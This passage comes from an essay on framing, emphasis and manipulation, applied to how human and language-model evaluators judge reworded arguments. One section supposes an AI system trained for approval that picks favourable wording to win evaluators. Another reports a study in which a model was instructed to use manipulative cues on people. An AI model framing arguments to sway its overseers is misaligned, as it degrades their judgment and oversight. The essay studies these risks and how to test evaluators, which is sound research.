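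To test this explanation, Macchi and Zulato rewrote the death figures so that readers could add them correctly. In surgery, 10 patients would die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. They tried this with 180 students, and then gave only death figures to 430 people online, some of whom read a third version that listed the deaths in each interval. The percentages choosing surgery were:

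| Experiment | How the text gave the figures | Survival wording | Death wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues | Running totals | 75% | 58% |
| Macchi and Zulato, first | Running totals | 81% | 20% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second | Running totals | 64% | 22% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second | "22 more", "34 more" | 73% | 71% |
| Macchi and Zulato, third | Running totals | – | 17% |
| Macchi and Zulato, third | "22 more", "34 more" | – | 69% |
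| Macchi and Zulato, third | Deaths in each interval | – | 59% |

When the arithmetic was clear, the framing effect almost disappeared. In the online experiment, 52% of those who read running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% in each of the other groups. Among those who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45% cited its long-term results, which are worse than surgery's.

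These results suggest that confusing arithmetic explains at least part of a famous example of misleading emphasis, but it may not explain all of the original effect. The gap between the two wordings was 61 percentage points among the Italian students and only 17 in the original study, so confusion may have been much more common in Italy.

Sarah Fisher argues that many framing effects may not violate description invariance, the principle that a rational person evaluates the same options in the same way however they are described. Framing effects are often thought to show that people are irrational because they seem to violate this principle. One reason she gives is that people don't always recognise that two descriptions are equivalent. An evaluator who accepts "a quarter fewer" and rejects "5 fewer in 100" may not know that they describe the same change. Telling her that the starting figure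 was 20 in 100 would help her more than warning her about bias.

### What a choice of wording reveals

Confusion about arithmetic can't explain why people respond differently to the beef labels, since most people can see that 75% lean beef is 25% fat. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, offer another reason why responding to the wording can be rational. They call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker used. Many logically equivalent descriptions are not information equivalent.

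For example, managers give more money to a research team if they hear its success rate than if they hear its failure rate. In their reference entry, Sher and McKenzie explain that people are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them than of a generally incompetent team with the same record. A manager who hears the success rate therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team, and can reasonably take this into account. Likewise, Ms Jackson could correctly infer from her doctor's choice to cite the death rate that the doctor was against the treatment, though not why.

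The philosopher Neil Levy has made a similar argument about nudges. He thinks well-designed nudges give people reasons, in the form of implicit recommendations. If a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level, pupils can reasonably take this as a sign that she recommends it. Levy therefore denies that well-designed nudges bypass reasoning, though critics and defenders of nudges often agree that nudges do, and disagree about whether this matters. He even argues that refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from them.

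Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but warns that a designer can use their good reasoning to lead them towards the designer's own ends. Parmer imagines a surgeon who suspects her patient will refuse an operation because he gives too much weight to its side effects, which include a feeding tube. She will tell him about the side effects either way, but she can choose whether to add that four out of five patients are free of cancer for at least five years or that one in five still has cancer after surgery. If he infers from the more hopeful figure that she recommends the operation, he is right, and she probably knows more about it than he does. But a surgeon who earned a fee for each operation could use the same words, and he would draw the same inference.

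People also respond to emphasis when they know that it gives them no information. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment in which people chose between options with several attributes. He set how much each attribute was worth, so he could tell when someone was neglecting one. Telling participants the value of a desirable attribute made them attend to it much more. This happened even when they already knew the value, could see that the message was redundant and knew that chance had determined who received it, so they couldn't have learned anything from the choice of message. Some framing effects must therefore work through attention, though information leakage may explain others.

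### Wording chosen for approval

The argument from information leakage works only if a speaker's choice of words depends on what she knows. This may not be true of an AI system that was rewarded in training for winning approval.

Suppose evaluators judge 200 reminder schemes, 100 of them worthwhile. Each scheme cuts missed appointments by a quarter. Clinic staff can describe a scheme favourably, by stating this reduction, or unfavourably, by saying that three quarters of missed appointments would still happen. The staff know things about their schemes that the text leaves out, and they use the favourable wording for 80 of the worthwhile schemes and 30 of the others. An evaluator who sees the favourable wording can infer that the scheme has a 73% chance of being worthwhile (80 out of 110).

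Suppose an AI system writes the arguments and, having learned that evaluators prefer the favourable wording, uses it for 95 of the worthwhile schemes and 95 of the others. The evaluator then learns nothing from the wording, and the chance that a scheme is worthwhile remains 50%. If years of staff proposals have taught her that favourable wording is a good sign, she will be 73% confident when she should be 50%. If staff and the AI system each write half of the arguments and she can't tell which is which, she should be about 58% confident.

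The inference would be sound again if the AI system used the favourable wording mainly for worthwhile schemes. Some systems may do this, since training on approval doesn't rule out other influences on what they write. But the evaluator would need evidence that this system does so before treating the wording as a sign that a scheme is worthwhile.

Levy's argument has a further problem when the reader is an evaluator. The AI system has already recommended the calls openly, by concluding that they are worthwhile. If the evaluator also counts its choice of words as a recommendation, she gives extra weight to an opinion that developers asked her to check. A patient can sensibly defer to a surgeon who knows more than he does, but an evaluator can't do her job by deferring to the system she is evaluating.

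### Language models as readers

Framing can affect model judges too. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording of the prompt raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. The study used 3,280 responses, but its results depend on the fixed prompts and the models selected.

Wording can still sway a model that has access to more information. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (2026) gave six models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, the models could open up to 0, 2, 3 or 4 of seven cards with further information. In most models, the gap in choices between the two wordings was smaller when they could read cards. But of the 18 combinations of model and card limit that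 allowed any reading, the gap fell within 10 percentage points in only 2, the wording still swayed the model in 10, and the other 6 were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The study also cites 2026 research by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of framing, so developers can't assume that one model judge will behave like another.

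Tests based on famous experiments may also measure the wrong thing. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on a choice of this kind. The model almost always chose the safe option under both wordings when the prompt didn't name the framing effect. Once the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option 99% of the time under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording. The effect was even larger in newly invented scenarios, so the model wasn't simply recalling the textbook percentages, but it may have been producing the behaviour it associates with the effect's name. A model judge grading reminder-call arguments wouldn't normally see the effect named.

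*Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models often confuses framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. This criticism applies to *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (2025, revised January 2026), in which Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 statements in Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. GPT-4 added to each statement a clause with the opposite sentiment. For example, it could turn "I won the highest prize" into "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven language models then judged whether each new statement was positive or negative overall.

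The models tended to change their judgments on the same statements as people did. The correlation was lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.52, and was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. Lior and colleagues call this human-like, but GPT-5-mini's answers account for only about 37% of the variation in people's (0.61 squared). Some of the rest must be noise, since each human score comes from only five judgments. People and all the models except GPT-4o changed their judgment more often when a positive clause came before or after a negative statement than when a negative clause came before or after a positive one.

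Losing all your friends is a new fact, so someone who judges the statement negative may just be weighing the evidence. WildFrame therefore shows how people and models combine good and bad news rather than how they respond to emphasis. Their disagreements are still informative. People unanimously judged the review "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive, apparently treating the price as a minor complaint, while GPT-5-mini judged it negative. Lior and colleagues suggest that the model may give too much weight to what follows a word like "but". If so, it might rate the reminder-call argument lower because it ends with "but the calls cost £50". Researchers could test this by swapping the clauses while keeping both facts.

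A smaller check in the same paper comes closer to testing rewording. When the researchers paraphrased the statements without changing the facts, the models kept their positive or negative judgment just over 70% of the time. Most arguments need more thought than a product review, but a rewriter could easily exploit a judge whose verdict changes in up to 30% of cases because of a paraphrase.

### One-sided news

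Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, tried to separate the effects of emotional wording from those of one-sidedness. They had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite news articles in four ways, combining neutral or extreme language with a balanced or one-sided account. After three reviewers compared the results, the researchers chose an article about the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Forty-five Americans read each rewrite, and another 45 people read the original. The researchers then told those who had read a rewrite that a language model had altered the article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings.

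The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, except for disgust, which had a five-point scale:

| Version | Bias | Imbalance of arguments | Disgust | Trust before disclosure | Trust after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.33 | 2.62 | 5.38 | – |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 3.07 | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 5.20 | 4.87 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.53 | 3.36 | 5.44 | 5.09 |
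| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.38 | 3.36 | 5.42 | 4.87 |

Extreme language made readers feel more disgust than the original did. But before disclosure, neither the language nor the one-sidedness had a statistically significant effect on ratings of bias, trust or imbalance. Readers of the neutral one-sided version hardly seemed to notice that it favoured one side. They had no other version to compare it with, and they couldn't tell from its calm tone that something was missing.

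Another possible explanation is that the one-sided versions were not very one-sided. The researchers used software to class each sentence as for, against or neutral, and calculated an entropy score, which is 0 if all the sentences take the same position and about 1.58 if the three positions are equally common. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions still scored 1.30 and 1.22. Some readers may also have paid little attention. The researchers discarded the written answers of 115 of the 225 participants as irrelevant, copied, too short, AI-generated or otherwise unusable, but kept those participants' ratings.

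According to the abstract, disclosure modestly improved trust, but in the results average trust fell by about a quarter of a point. It fell for the three versions with extreme language or a missing side and rose for the neutral, balanced one. The disclosure criterion would predict this pattern if readers withdrew their trust on learning how a text had misled them. However, none of the changes for individual versions was statistically significant, and readers may have been reacting to the original article rather than to learning that a model had changed it.

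The prompts for one-sided versions told the models to omit opposing views, so this isn't purely a test of emphasis either. An evaluator who reads that calls save £150, but not that they cost £50, is judging a different argument. Emphasis can have a similar effect even when nothing is omitted, if the cost appears where she is unlikely to take it in.

### Matching stress to weight

The stress on each consideration should match its weight in the argument. A consideration has a lot of weight if the conclusion could easily change because of it. This rule follows from Noggle's idea that attention should go to what is most relevant. A ban on emphasis would be useless, since something has to come first.

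In the reminder-call argument, the calls save three times what they cost. They would lose money if they prevented fewer than 1.7 missed appointments in every 100 instead of 5, if a missed appointment wasted less than £10 instead of £30, or if 100 calls cost more than £150 instead of £50. The argument therefore holds even if any one of these figures is off by up to a factor of three, and the figure most likely to be that far off deserves the most emphasis. If nobody has checked whether the £50 includes staff time, which might add £120, the cost deserves the most emphasis. A writer who followed the rule would put this doubt near the beginning. The emphatic version puts the cost at the end, and an AI system that chose its wording to win approval would have little reason to move it.

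The rule must account for readers as well as the text. Conlon found that people paid too little attention to some attributes even before he gave them any extra information. If evaluators habitually overlook costs, a writer may need to stress the cost more than its weight alone would justify for them to give it the right amount of attention.

The rule is much harder to apply when people disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves. Suppose the clinic treats sexually transmitted infections, and a patient's relatives sometimes answer the phone. One evaluator thinks protecting patients' privacy matters far more than saving £100. Another thinks such calls seldom reveal anything and the clinic needs the money. Whether the text starts with privacy or with the saving, it favours one evaluator's view.

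Giving both considerations equal space, as the balanced news articles were supposed to do, doesn't avoid the problem, because it suggests that they matter about equally, which neither evaluator believes. The AI system could instead ask each evaluator what she cares about most and put that first, but then it would resemble Green, the candidate who used polls to decide which arguments to give voters. If the system based the emphasis on its own view of how much each consideration matters, it would have to decide how much privacy matters, and an evaluator who followed its emphasis would be adopting its answer to the question she was supposed to judge.

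The most honest course is probably to state the disagreement: "The calls save £100 per hundred, but relatives may learn about some appointments. Whether to make the calls depends on how much that matters." One consideration still comes first, but the evaluator can see that she has to weigh the two herself.

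## Testing rewordings on human and model evaluators

Even if a writer aims for clear sentences, fitting emotion and well-placed emphasis, developers still have to test how a rewording affects evaluators. The obvious test, whether more of them accept the argument, doesn't show how the rewording persuaded them. Suppose 60% of evaluators accept the convoluted draft of the reminder-call argument, 80% accept the clear version and 75% accept the vivid one. Both rewordings raised acceptance, but possibly in different ways.

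### A flawed copy of the argument

As the £8 example showed, developers learn more if they also reword an argument that evaluators should reject. Suppose 100 calls cost £200 instead of £50. The calls still save £150, so the clinic loses £50 on every 100 calls, but the flawed copy of the argument keeps the conclusion that the calls save more than they cost. The developers then write a clear and a vivid version of this copy, changing only what the new cost requires. In the vivid version, for example, a call to Maria would have cost £2 rather than 50p.

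Each evaluator reads only one of the six texts, because someone who has found the flaw in one version will look for it in the next. The developers tell evaluators to judge only whether the calls save the clinic more than they cost, so that concern for patients' health isn't a reason to accept the flawed copy.

The results might be:

| Wording | Accept the sound argument | Accept the flawed copy | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
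|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Clear | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Vivid | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* explains how it applies to arguments. A person accepts an argument if it seems stronger than her threshold. Sound arguments seem stronger than flawed ones on average, but the two groups overlap in how strong they seem, so with any threshold she will accept some flawed arguments, reject some sound ones, or both.

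Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average strengths of the two kinds, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share accepting the sound argument) − z(share accepting the flawed copy)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(60%) is 0.253 because 60% of the curve lies below a point 0.253 standard deviations above its middle. The calculations are:

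- Convoluted: 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51
- Clear: 0.842 − (−0.674) = 1.52
- Vivid: 0.674 − 0.176 = 0.50

The threshold score, c, is minus the average of the same two z values, and a lower score means evaluators accept arguments more readily. The clear version made evaluators much better at telling the sound argument from the flawed one. The vivid version didn't change discrimination but lowered the threshold, so evaluators accepted both the sound and the flawed argument more often.

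Subtracting the percentage of flawed arguments accepted from the percentage of sound ones is simpler than calculating d′, but the result depends on the evaluator's threshold for accepting an argument. An evaluator with a d′ of 0.51 might accept 60% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones, a gap of 20 points. If she became much more lenient but no worse at telling them apart, she might accept 90% and 78%, a gap of only 12 points.

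Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, used this approach to study legibility. They gave 76 psychology undergraduates 64 syllogisms each (short arguments from two premises to a conclusion), half of them valid. Some students read them in a plain black font and others in a pale grey imitation of brush lettering. Students who read the brush lettering were worse at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones, with a discrimination score of 0.51 compared with 0.92 for the plain font, although earlier research had suggested that a difficult font makes people think harder. The font had no clear effect on how much more readily students accepted believable conclusions than unbelievable ones.

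In the experiment with coloured text, people were more willing to believe claims they couldn't check from the text when it was easy to read. But a reader can check a syllogism from its premises, and legible text makes this easier.

### What the scores leave open

The scores can't show why evaluators became more willing to accept the vivid version. They may have lowered their threshold for accepting it, or both copies may have seemed stronger by the same amount. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, point out that these explanations fit the same data equally well. They were discussing the believability of conclusions, but the same problem applies to wordings. They also note that people tend not to change their thresholds from one item to the next. So if evaluators read many arguments with the wordings randomly mixed, the vivid ones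 probably seemed stronger. Evaluators are no better at finding flaws under either explanation, but only the second involves a false belief about the argument's strength, which is what matters on Noggle's account.

The formula for d′ also assumes that sound and flawed arguments vary equally in apparent strength. Trippas and colleagues warn that this is often untrue. If flawed arguments varied only 0.8 times as much as sound ones, a corrected d′ would rise slightly, from 0.50 for the convoluted draft to 0.59 for the vivid version. Researchers can estimate the correction by asking people how confident they are in each verdict.

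Chance matters more than either of these problems when the groups are small. With 100 evaluators reading each text, the clear version's advantage of 1.0 has a margin of error of about 0.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the margin is about as wide for the comparison between the vivid version and the draft, so the vivid version could have improved or damaged discrimination by half a point without anyone noticing. Developers would need around 2,600 evaluators for each text to narrow the margin to 0.1. They would need fewer if each evaluator judged many arguments, and they should use many arguments anyway, because a wording that suits reminder calls may not suit other subjects.

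### When evaluators are right more often but reason no better

Suppose 90% of the arguments evaluators see in their ordinary work are sound, and evaluators respond to these arguments as they did to the reminder calls. With the convoluted wording, they accept 60% of the sound arguments and reject 60% of the flawed ones, so they are right 60% of the time. With the vivid wording, they accept 75% of the sound arguments and reject 43% of the flawed ones, so they are right about 72% of the time (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 43%).

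Developers who care only about correct verdicts would therefore prefer the vivid wording to the draft, even though it doesn't help anyone see why an argument is right or wrong. Similarly, the doctor's choice of wording led Gorin's depressed patient to a good decision without improving his reasoning. An evaluator who accepted every argument without reading it would be right 90% of the time, more often than evaluators who read the vivid wording.

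The improvement depends on most arguments being sound. If only half are sound, evaluators are right 59% of the time with the vivid wording, slightly less often than with the draft. If one in ten is sound, they are right 46% of the time. Training could itself reduce the share of sound arguments, because evaluators approve vivid but flawed arguments 57% of the time, which weakens the incentive to avoid flaws.

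Even when 90% of arguments are sound, the vivid wording makes the accepted ones slightly less reliable. About 7% of the arguments that evaluators accept in the draft wording are flawed, compared with 8% in the vivid wording and 3% in the clear one. A more respectful way to lower an evaluator's threshold is to tell her that nine arguments in ten are sound. She can then decide how much benefit of the doubt to give, and change her mind if the proportion changes.

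### Flaws that are hard to plant

A test with planted flaws shows only how evaluators respond to those flaws. The clear version was likely to pass with the £200 copy, where the mistake is in the arithmetic, but it would probably fail with a copy that left out staff time. An evaluator may also reject the £200 copy for the wrong reason, such as thinking £2 is too much for a phone call. Developers should plant several kinds of flaw, preferably ones the AI system has made itself, and should not let the person writing the rewordings know which flaws will be used.

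Developers can't add every kind of flaw to a copy of an argument. Suppose a clinic must weigh £100 in savings against the risk that a relative learns about a patient's infection. Developers can falsify the £100 or exaggerate the risk, but they can't write a version that gives privacy the wrong weight unless they have already decided how much privacy matters.

### Tests that need no flawed copy

Developers can use other tests in such cases, or to check the results of the main one. One is to ask evaluators questions about the argument after their verdict, such as how much 100 calls save. If the clear version increases both correct answers and agreement with a sound argument, better understanding is a plausible cause. But the question may prompt an evaluator to do a sum that played no part in her verdict. Developers also can't simply compare the verdicts of people who answered correctly on each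 version. If 50 readers in 100 understand the draft and 80 in 100 understand the clear version, the second group includes people who find arithmetic harder, and they may judge arguments differently for that reason.

Developers can also use the disclosure criterion as a test by telling evaluators what changed and why, then asking for a new verdict. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people talked with an AI agent that was trying to push them towards a negative belief. Without a warning, they moved by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale. When the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, they moved by an average of 3.3 points and were just as confident in their final beliefs. People varied widely in both groups.

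This shows that disclosure can greatly reduce an AI system's influence. But the participants may have recognised particular tactics, or they may have stopped trusting an agent that kept setting off warnings. Research on Bad News, a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation, gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of all the available data on the game. In all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical of headlines in general without making them better at telling true news from false.

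Developers can check whether a disclosure helps evaluators judge or only makes them warier by giving it to readers of both the sound and flawed copies. If acceptance falls from 75% to 60% for the vivid sound version and from 57% to 40% for the vivid flawed one, d′ is still about 0.5 and evaluators have only become warier. If acceptance falls to 72% and 35% instead, d′ rises to 0.97, so the disclosure has helped them judge.

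Another test is to argue for the opposite conclusion just as vividly from the same facts. Suppose one text uses the facts about money, missed diagnoses and privacy to conclude that the clinic should make the calls, and another uses them to conclude that it should not. If 75% of one group accept the first text and 60% of a similar group accept the second, the total is 135%. So at least 35% of people would have accepted whichever text they read, even though the conclusions contradict each other.

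This works well for disputes about values, because nobody has to know the right answer. It is less informative if the texts use different facts, since both may then give readers good reasons. It can also fail if one story is better than the other, or if evaluators take "accept" to mean "agree that there is a reasonable case". Asking them what the clinic should do avoids the last problem.

Developers could also show an evaluator two wordings side by side. Someone who accepted the calls because they cut missed appointments "by a quarter" might reconsider when she also sees "5 more patients in every 100 attend". If she doesn't, she may have had good reasons all along, or she may not want to look inconsistent. She may also miss an extra premise in one version, as people often do when they compare a statement with its restatement. Because she can learn from the second wording what the first left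 out, her answer doesn't show how she would have judged either one alone.

A last option is to ask again after a week, in case the effect of an upsetting story has worn off. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a study of 120 people, found that appeals to authority had the strongest effect and that people recovered from them most slowly, so a delay long enough for one kind of influence to fade may be too short for another. Evaluators may also forget good reasons. If they forget the £150 but remember Maria, the delay could remove the clear version's advantage and leave the vivid version's intact.

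### Google's test of harmful manipulation

The largest of these experiments instead counted manipulative tactics directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 language model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and leaves the person in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state. This definition combines several of the philosophical views.

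They measured the process and the outcome separately. For the process, they counted replies that contained any of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against a group, making people doubt the information around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. For the outcome, they recorded changes in what people believed and did.

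Participants rated their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement before and after learning more about it. One group talked with a model instructed to win them over using manipulative cues. Google DeepMind (2026) calls such instructions simulated misuse. A second group talked with a model that had the same hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, but no instruction to use the cues. A third group read one-sided information cards. The researchers then offered everyone a chance to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, investments and supplements were fictitious, and participants learned this at the end.

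The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations. In that part of the study, the results were:

| | Model told to use cues | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Existing view grew much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched to the other side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
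| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first model used cues more than three times as often as the second but was hardly any more persuasive, and the other rows show no statistically significant differences between them. Both models did better than the cards on everything except donations, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

The other topics gave different results. With investments, 49% of people who talked to the first model became much more committed to their original choice, compared with 42% for the second model and 17% for the cards. With supplements, the figures were 59%, 50% and 58%, so the second model, which had no instructions to manipulate, did worse than the cards. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures. A developer who tests a wording on British evaluators judging investments therefore learns little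 about how Indian evaluators would judge medical advice.

Manipulative cues didn't reliably predict changes in belief. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it turned them against a group or made them doubt the information around them. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt mostly when people were already resisting it.

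The cues are also hard to identify. The researchers used a model judge to find them, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed only slightly with the model judge, and their agreement with the lay participants was no better than chance. This is roughly what one would expect from Ackerman's view of manipulation.

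The definitions may be part of the problem. An appeal to fear counts as manipulation only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, but an appeal to guilt counts if it makes someone feel that they have done wrong, whether or not they have. By that definition, Janice's father manipulates her even if she has embezzled money and he is right to tell her to return it.

The study measured whether beliefs changed, which doesn't show whether they became more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the conversations about investments may have persuaded more people than the cards did because the model explained the funds better. They could test this by having the model argue a sound case in some conversations and a flawed one in others, then comparing how often it persuaded people.

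### What manipulation could mean for a model judge

Developers can run the main test on model judges as well as people, but it is less clear that the philosophers' accounts apply to models. A model judge can multiply 5 by £30, compare the result with £200 and reject the flawed copy. If Maria's story stops it from doing the sum, the story has bypassed an ability that resembles part of a person's rational capacities. But those capacities also include weighing options by one's own values, and a judge that applies whatever standard its developers give it may have no values of its own.

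Some of the other accounts apply to model judges better than others. A model that misreports the cost of the calls has something that works like a false belief, but it is much more doubtful that a model could have an unfitting fear. Cohen's metaphor of operating a person like a machine is awkward to apply, because a model is already a machine. Klenk's account needs no change, because Tom is just as indifferent to reasons when his readers are models.

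Covert influence normally requires a target who could have been aware of it, but *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes something similar in models. The researchers rewrote complaints in the styles of different kinds of people and asked models to decide on a remedy. GPT-4o-mini's decisions varied with the writers' style, but its descriptions of them hardly did. It labelled 96% of the writers "young" and 92% "college". Asking the model to describe the writers would therefore not have shown developers what was affecting its decisions.

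People who rely on a model as a judge don't have to settle whether it has been manipulated. If it approves a bad recommendation because of the wording, they are worse off whatever happens inside the model. They need a judge that can tell good arguments from bad ones (discrimination) and that gives the same verdict on different wordings of the same argument (consistency).

A judge needs to be both accurate and consistent. One that accepts every argument is perfectly consistent but can't tell good arguments from bad ones. One that is right 80% of the time on each of two wordings can still disagree with itself on 40% of the arguments, if it makes its mistakes on different ones. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine openly available models on questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and found that accuracy on each phrasing of a question didn't guarantee consistent answers when the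 phrasing changed and the facts stayed the same.

### Judging every version afresh

People can't unlearn that the calls save £150 once they have read the clear version, but a model judge starts fresh if developers open a new session each time and carry over no memory from earlier ones. The same judge can therefore read all six reminder-call texts, and hundreds of other arguments, and judge each one 20 times. Developers can then compare how one judge responds to different wordings, instead of comparing groups of people who may differ in other ways.

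Repetition also shows how often the judge's verdict changes when the text hasn't. If the judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time on an identical text and 90% of the time on a reworded one, only about half of the disagreement after rewording is due to the rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026) used this kind of comparison to study the instructions given to 25 model judges. On all four of its tasks, verdicts agreed less often when the instructions were reworded than when they were repeated unchanged.

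A model evaluator's results depend on both the model and its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models two sets of judging instructions with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both sets for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 7 of 10. Ten questions are too few to estimate precisely how often the preferred answer changes, but they show that developers should repeat the main test with several sets of instructions.

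Asking one model judge 100 times is also different from asking 100 people, because if the judge always overlooks staff time, all 100 verdicts will contain that mistake. Different models may share mistakes too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among model judges didn't reliably improve accuracy, because their errors were not independent.

The distinction between discrimination and threshold is also useful for models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for model judges, whose accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Their rate of leniency varied more, falling from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. In one subset of the answers, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones, a difference that accuracy alone would have hidden. *System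 Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the clarity of their system prompts affected their response threshold but had no significant effect on discrimination.

That result concerns the clarity of instructions rather than arguments, so it doesn't conflict with the hope that clear arguments help judges find flaws. The analogy with people is also imperfect. Paying someone more for one kind of correct answer can change her threshold without changing what she can perceive, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, changed both its threshold and its discrimination.

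### Style, length and certainty

Measurements from 2026 show that irrelevant features of a text still affect model judges, some much more than others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding harmless padding to answers produced a bias score of 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger models'. Better judges appear harder to sway, but a system that produces thousands of arguments could still gain a good deal from a weakness that changes 12% of verdicts.

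*Same Facts, Different Remedy* estimates that the irrelevant delivery of a complaint affected decisions roughly four to seven times as much as its relevant content. This ratio is less alarming than it sounds because the rewrites were designed to change the style and not the facts, so content had much less opportunity to affect decisions. One model in the study, Jev, mostly followed the content when judging what remedy was appropriate.

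Judges do not always reward emotional or authoritative writing. The older models in Chen and Eger's study mostly favoured emotional arguments, but newer judges may do the opposite. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) changed the emotional tone of either the better or the worse of two answers. Its judges' median robustness rate was 0.97 before the change, 0.30 when the better answer became emotional, and 0.99 when the worse one did. This suggests that the judges marked emotional answers down. Adding a citation had a similar effect. A judge that applies a higher threshold to all emotional writing will reject an appropriate fire warning along with a manipulative one.

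The effect of changing expressed certainty is harder to interpret, because "the calls may save money" and "the calls save money" are different claims. A model asked only to improve the wording can easily change one into the other, which *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls certainty distortion. Developers should check for it before testing a rewording, since a judge that responds to the change may have read both versions correctly.

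*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, July 2026) compared 19 ways of telling a model something false, such as that London is the capital of France. The researchers used 3,462 facts and 18 fairly small, openly available models. After each statement, they asked separately whether London was the capital and whether Paris was, and counted a model as persuaded only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. They left out facts that a model didn't already know, and two models that knew too few.

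Across the remaining 16 models, acceptance of the false claim was significantly higher than average when the speaker used a formal tone, cited an authority, appealed to emotion, talked as if to a child or gave an order ("Remember that London is the capital of France"). Acceptance was lower when the speaker said the claim "might" be true, put it as a question or presented it as someone else's belief. Adding "definitely" made no significant difference. Larger models were generally harder to persuade, at least in two of the three model families.

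Some of these results are sensible responses to what the speaker said. A speaker who says "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't claim that the brother is right, so a model has less reason to accept his belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" increased acceptance, but a model that answers "yes" may only be accepting the premise for the sake of argument. The formal tone is better evidence of a stylistic effect, because "the sovereign capital of the French Republic" refers to the same city as "the capital of France".

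Du and colleagues tested only false claims, which is like testing only the flawed copy of the reminder-call argument. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a formal tone lowers models' threshold for accepting claims in general or makes them worse at telling true claims from false ones. A lower threshold would also make models readier to accept true claims they would otherwise doubt.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) included true claims but instead tested whether models would acknowledge that a user held a belief. The right answer doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. Yet when users said "I vaguely remember", the ten models tested were 50 percentage points more accurate for true claims than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate for true claims. Telling the models not to check the facts narrowed the gap and improved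 their overall accuracy, so at least part of the problem was that they had misunderstood the task. If a wording sways a model judge, its developer should therefore check the judge's instructions before concluding that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one.
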